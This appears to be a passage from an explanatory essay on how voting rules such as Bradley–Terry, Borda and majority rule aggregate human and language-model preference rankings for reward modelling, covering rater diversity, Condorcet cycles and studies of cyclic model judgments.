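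The similarity between two outputs can also affect how people judge them, which Bradley–Terry doesn't account for. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested this on 1.8 million LMArena votes. Between versions of the same model, the votes were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings implied. The ratio was 1.26 for models of different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. It was larger when the answers were more similar in wording and formatting.

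Its explanation is that people comparing near-copies concentrate on the few details that differ. A reward model that learns from comparisons between very different answers may therefore predict a split that is too close to even when two answers are similar. This mainly affects the size of the rewards. Correcting for similarity hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, and it doesn't reverse any majority between two outputs.

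### Who the raters are and what they see

A rule can treat all ballots fairly and still give a poor result if the ballots come from the wrong people. HH contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, an average of almost 1,500 each. The data don't show who made which comparison, so nobody can check whether a few people's tastes dominate. PRISM identifies its annotators, of whom there are about 1,500, and Community Alignment identifies its 3,603. Both include subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnic group, covering the United States and Britain in PRISM and five countries in Community Alignment.

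Whether Borda and majority rule disagree can depend on who is in the group. In the ten-rater example, four raters (40%) prefer B. If we reweight the ballots to match the population, the rules disagree only when people like those four make up between about 37% and half of it. Below that range both rules pick A, and above it both pick B.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, people chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. Some leaned towards religion and tradition, for example, and others towards secular reasoning, economic security or self-expression. Opinions varied widely within every country, so balancing a sample by nationality alone would miss much of the disagreement.

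The researchers then asked 21 language models the same questions. In English, nearly all the answers were secular and favoured self-expression, which matched the preferences of only 41% of the people. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one was traditional in 15% of cases. In the other cases, a rater who wants a traditional answer cannot express that preference by ranking the four. The Condorcet winner among four similar outputs may be an answer that most people would reject if they could see an alternative.

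Asking a model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised that figure to 60%, and Community Alignment used this method. The extra variety lets researchers learn about more preferences, but it also changes the mix of alternatives and therefore the Borda scores.

More representative sampling won't help if raters understand the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each can rate consistently, so repeating items won't reveal the difference. A developer has to ask raters how they interpreted the question, or check whether groups that agree on most items diverge on particular ones.

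### Counting cycles and majority winners

We know of no published count of how often human rankings of model outputs produce a Condorcet winner, a Condorcet loser or a cycle, or of how often Borda and majority rule pick different outputs from those rankings. Such a count requires at least three outputs per prompt, several people who each rank all of them, and access to each person's ranking. Each of the large datasets lacks at least one of these.

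Combining judgments from different people isn't a good substitute for having the same people judge every pair. In a population with the same mix of opinions as the ten raters, if a different randomly drawn person judges each pair, the results form a cycle 24% of the time. With a different group of five for each pair, they still do so 22% of the time. If the same five people rank all three outputs, a cycle is impossible, because everyone in this population puts A either first or last. A developer who used different people for each pair would therefore find many cycles caused by the sampling rather than by anyone's opinions.

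Whole models get more votes than single outputs do, so researchers have looked for cycles among models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied several majority methods to 33,000 votes on 20 models from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). The rankings mostly matched the usual ratings, but three of the lower-ranked models formed a cycle. The 190 pairs of models averaged only about 174 votes each, including ties, so chance could easily have produced the cycle.

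Data from outside AI suggest that real cycles may be rare when people judge similar things. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) checked a well-known survey in which people ranked types of sushi. Every set of three types had a Condorcet winner, so no three formed a cycle. Liu and colleagues showed in theory that cycles become almost certain as the number of outputs grows, but their result assumes far less agreement among raters than the sushi survey found.

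The same study tested a stricter property, strong transitivity. It requires that if most people prefer X to Y and most prefer Y to Z, the majority preferring X to Z is larger than either of those two majorities. This held for 69% of the sets of three in one selected group of people and for 77% among everyone.

Strong transitivity guarantees that Borda and majority rule agree. If X beats Y and every set of three outputs has the property, then X does at least as well as Y against every other output, so X has the higher Borda total. Bradley–Terry implies strong transitivity, so if raters shared one set of rewards and differed only through the random noise that Bradley–Terry assumes, the two rules would pick the same output given enough raters. A conflict that persists with many raters is therefore a sign that people want different things, or that their mistakes follow some other pattern.

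The ten-rater example lacks the property because A's majority over C, 60%, would have to exceed B's majority over C, which is 90%. In the sushi data, the two rules could disagree only in the 23% to 31% of cases that also lack the property, and they would still agree in many of those. A developer with complete rankings can calculate directly how often the rules disagree. For 200 prompts with fifteen raters each, this would take 3,000 rankings. If Borda and majority rule conflicted on 5% of the prompts, the uncertainty from the choice of prompts would be about three percentage points either way.

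### Cycles in language models' preferences

Developers often replace raters with language models, whose judgments do form cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a model's choices often combine several orders, each free of cycles, much as an electorate's choices do. The usual explanation for the cycles is noise around a single order. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They repeated each comparison with different wordings and in both display orders.

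They first tested strong transitivity, which choices should satisfy on average if they come from a single order plus independent noise. The violations were too large to be noise in nearly all cases, even with the wording and display order held fixed. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

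They then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. For each comparison, the mixture either uses one of several sets of scores, selected at random, or sometimes ignores the scores and picks a winner at random. The mixture often predicted new comparisons better than a single set of scores did. The effective number of orders for the car dilemmas ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

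The orders needn't represent different values. It took almost five orders to explain OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations, where there is a right answer. The method became less reliable with five orders in tests on artificial data, so the highest figures are uncertain. For Gemma 3 12B, one order was enough in three of the four tasks, so a mixture of orders can't explain any violations in those three.

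The transitivity test could be useful for human raters if each set of three outputs were arranged by majority. Chawla and colleagues arrange them by Borda score before looking for violations. In the ten-rater example, that gives the order B, A, C, and the test finds no violations because B's 90% majority over C is the largest. Arranging the outputs by majority gives A, B, C and reveals the shortfall of 30 percentage points that makes the two rules disagree.

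Even a model judge without cycles may be a poor replacement for people. The effective number of orders in answers to the car dilemmas was 2.57 for humans and 1 for Gemma 4 31B, so repeated ballots from that model would miss much of the disagreement among people. In the ChatGPT study, a language model that saw the participants' queries and personal information predicted their preferred answer only 59.6% of the time. It also chose answers that used personal information much more often than the participants did.
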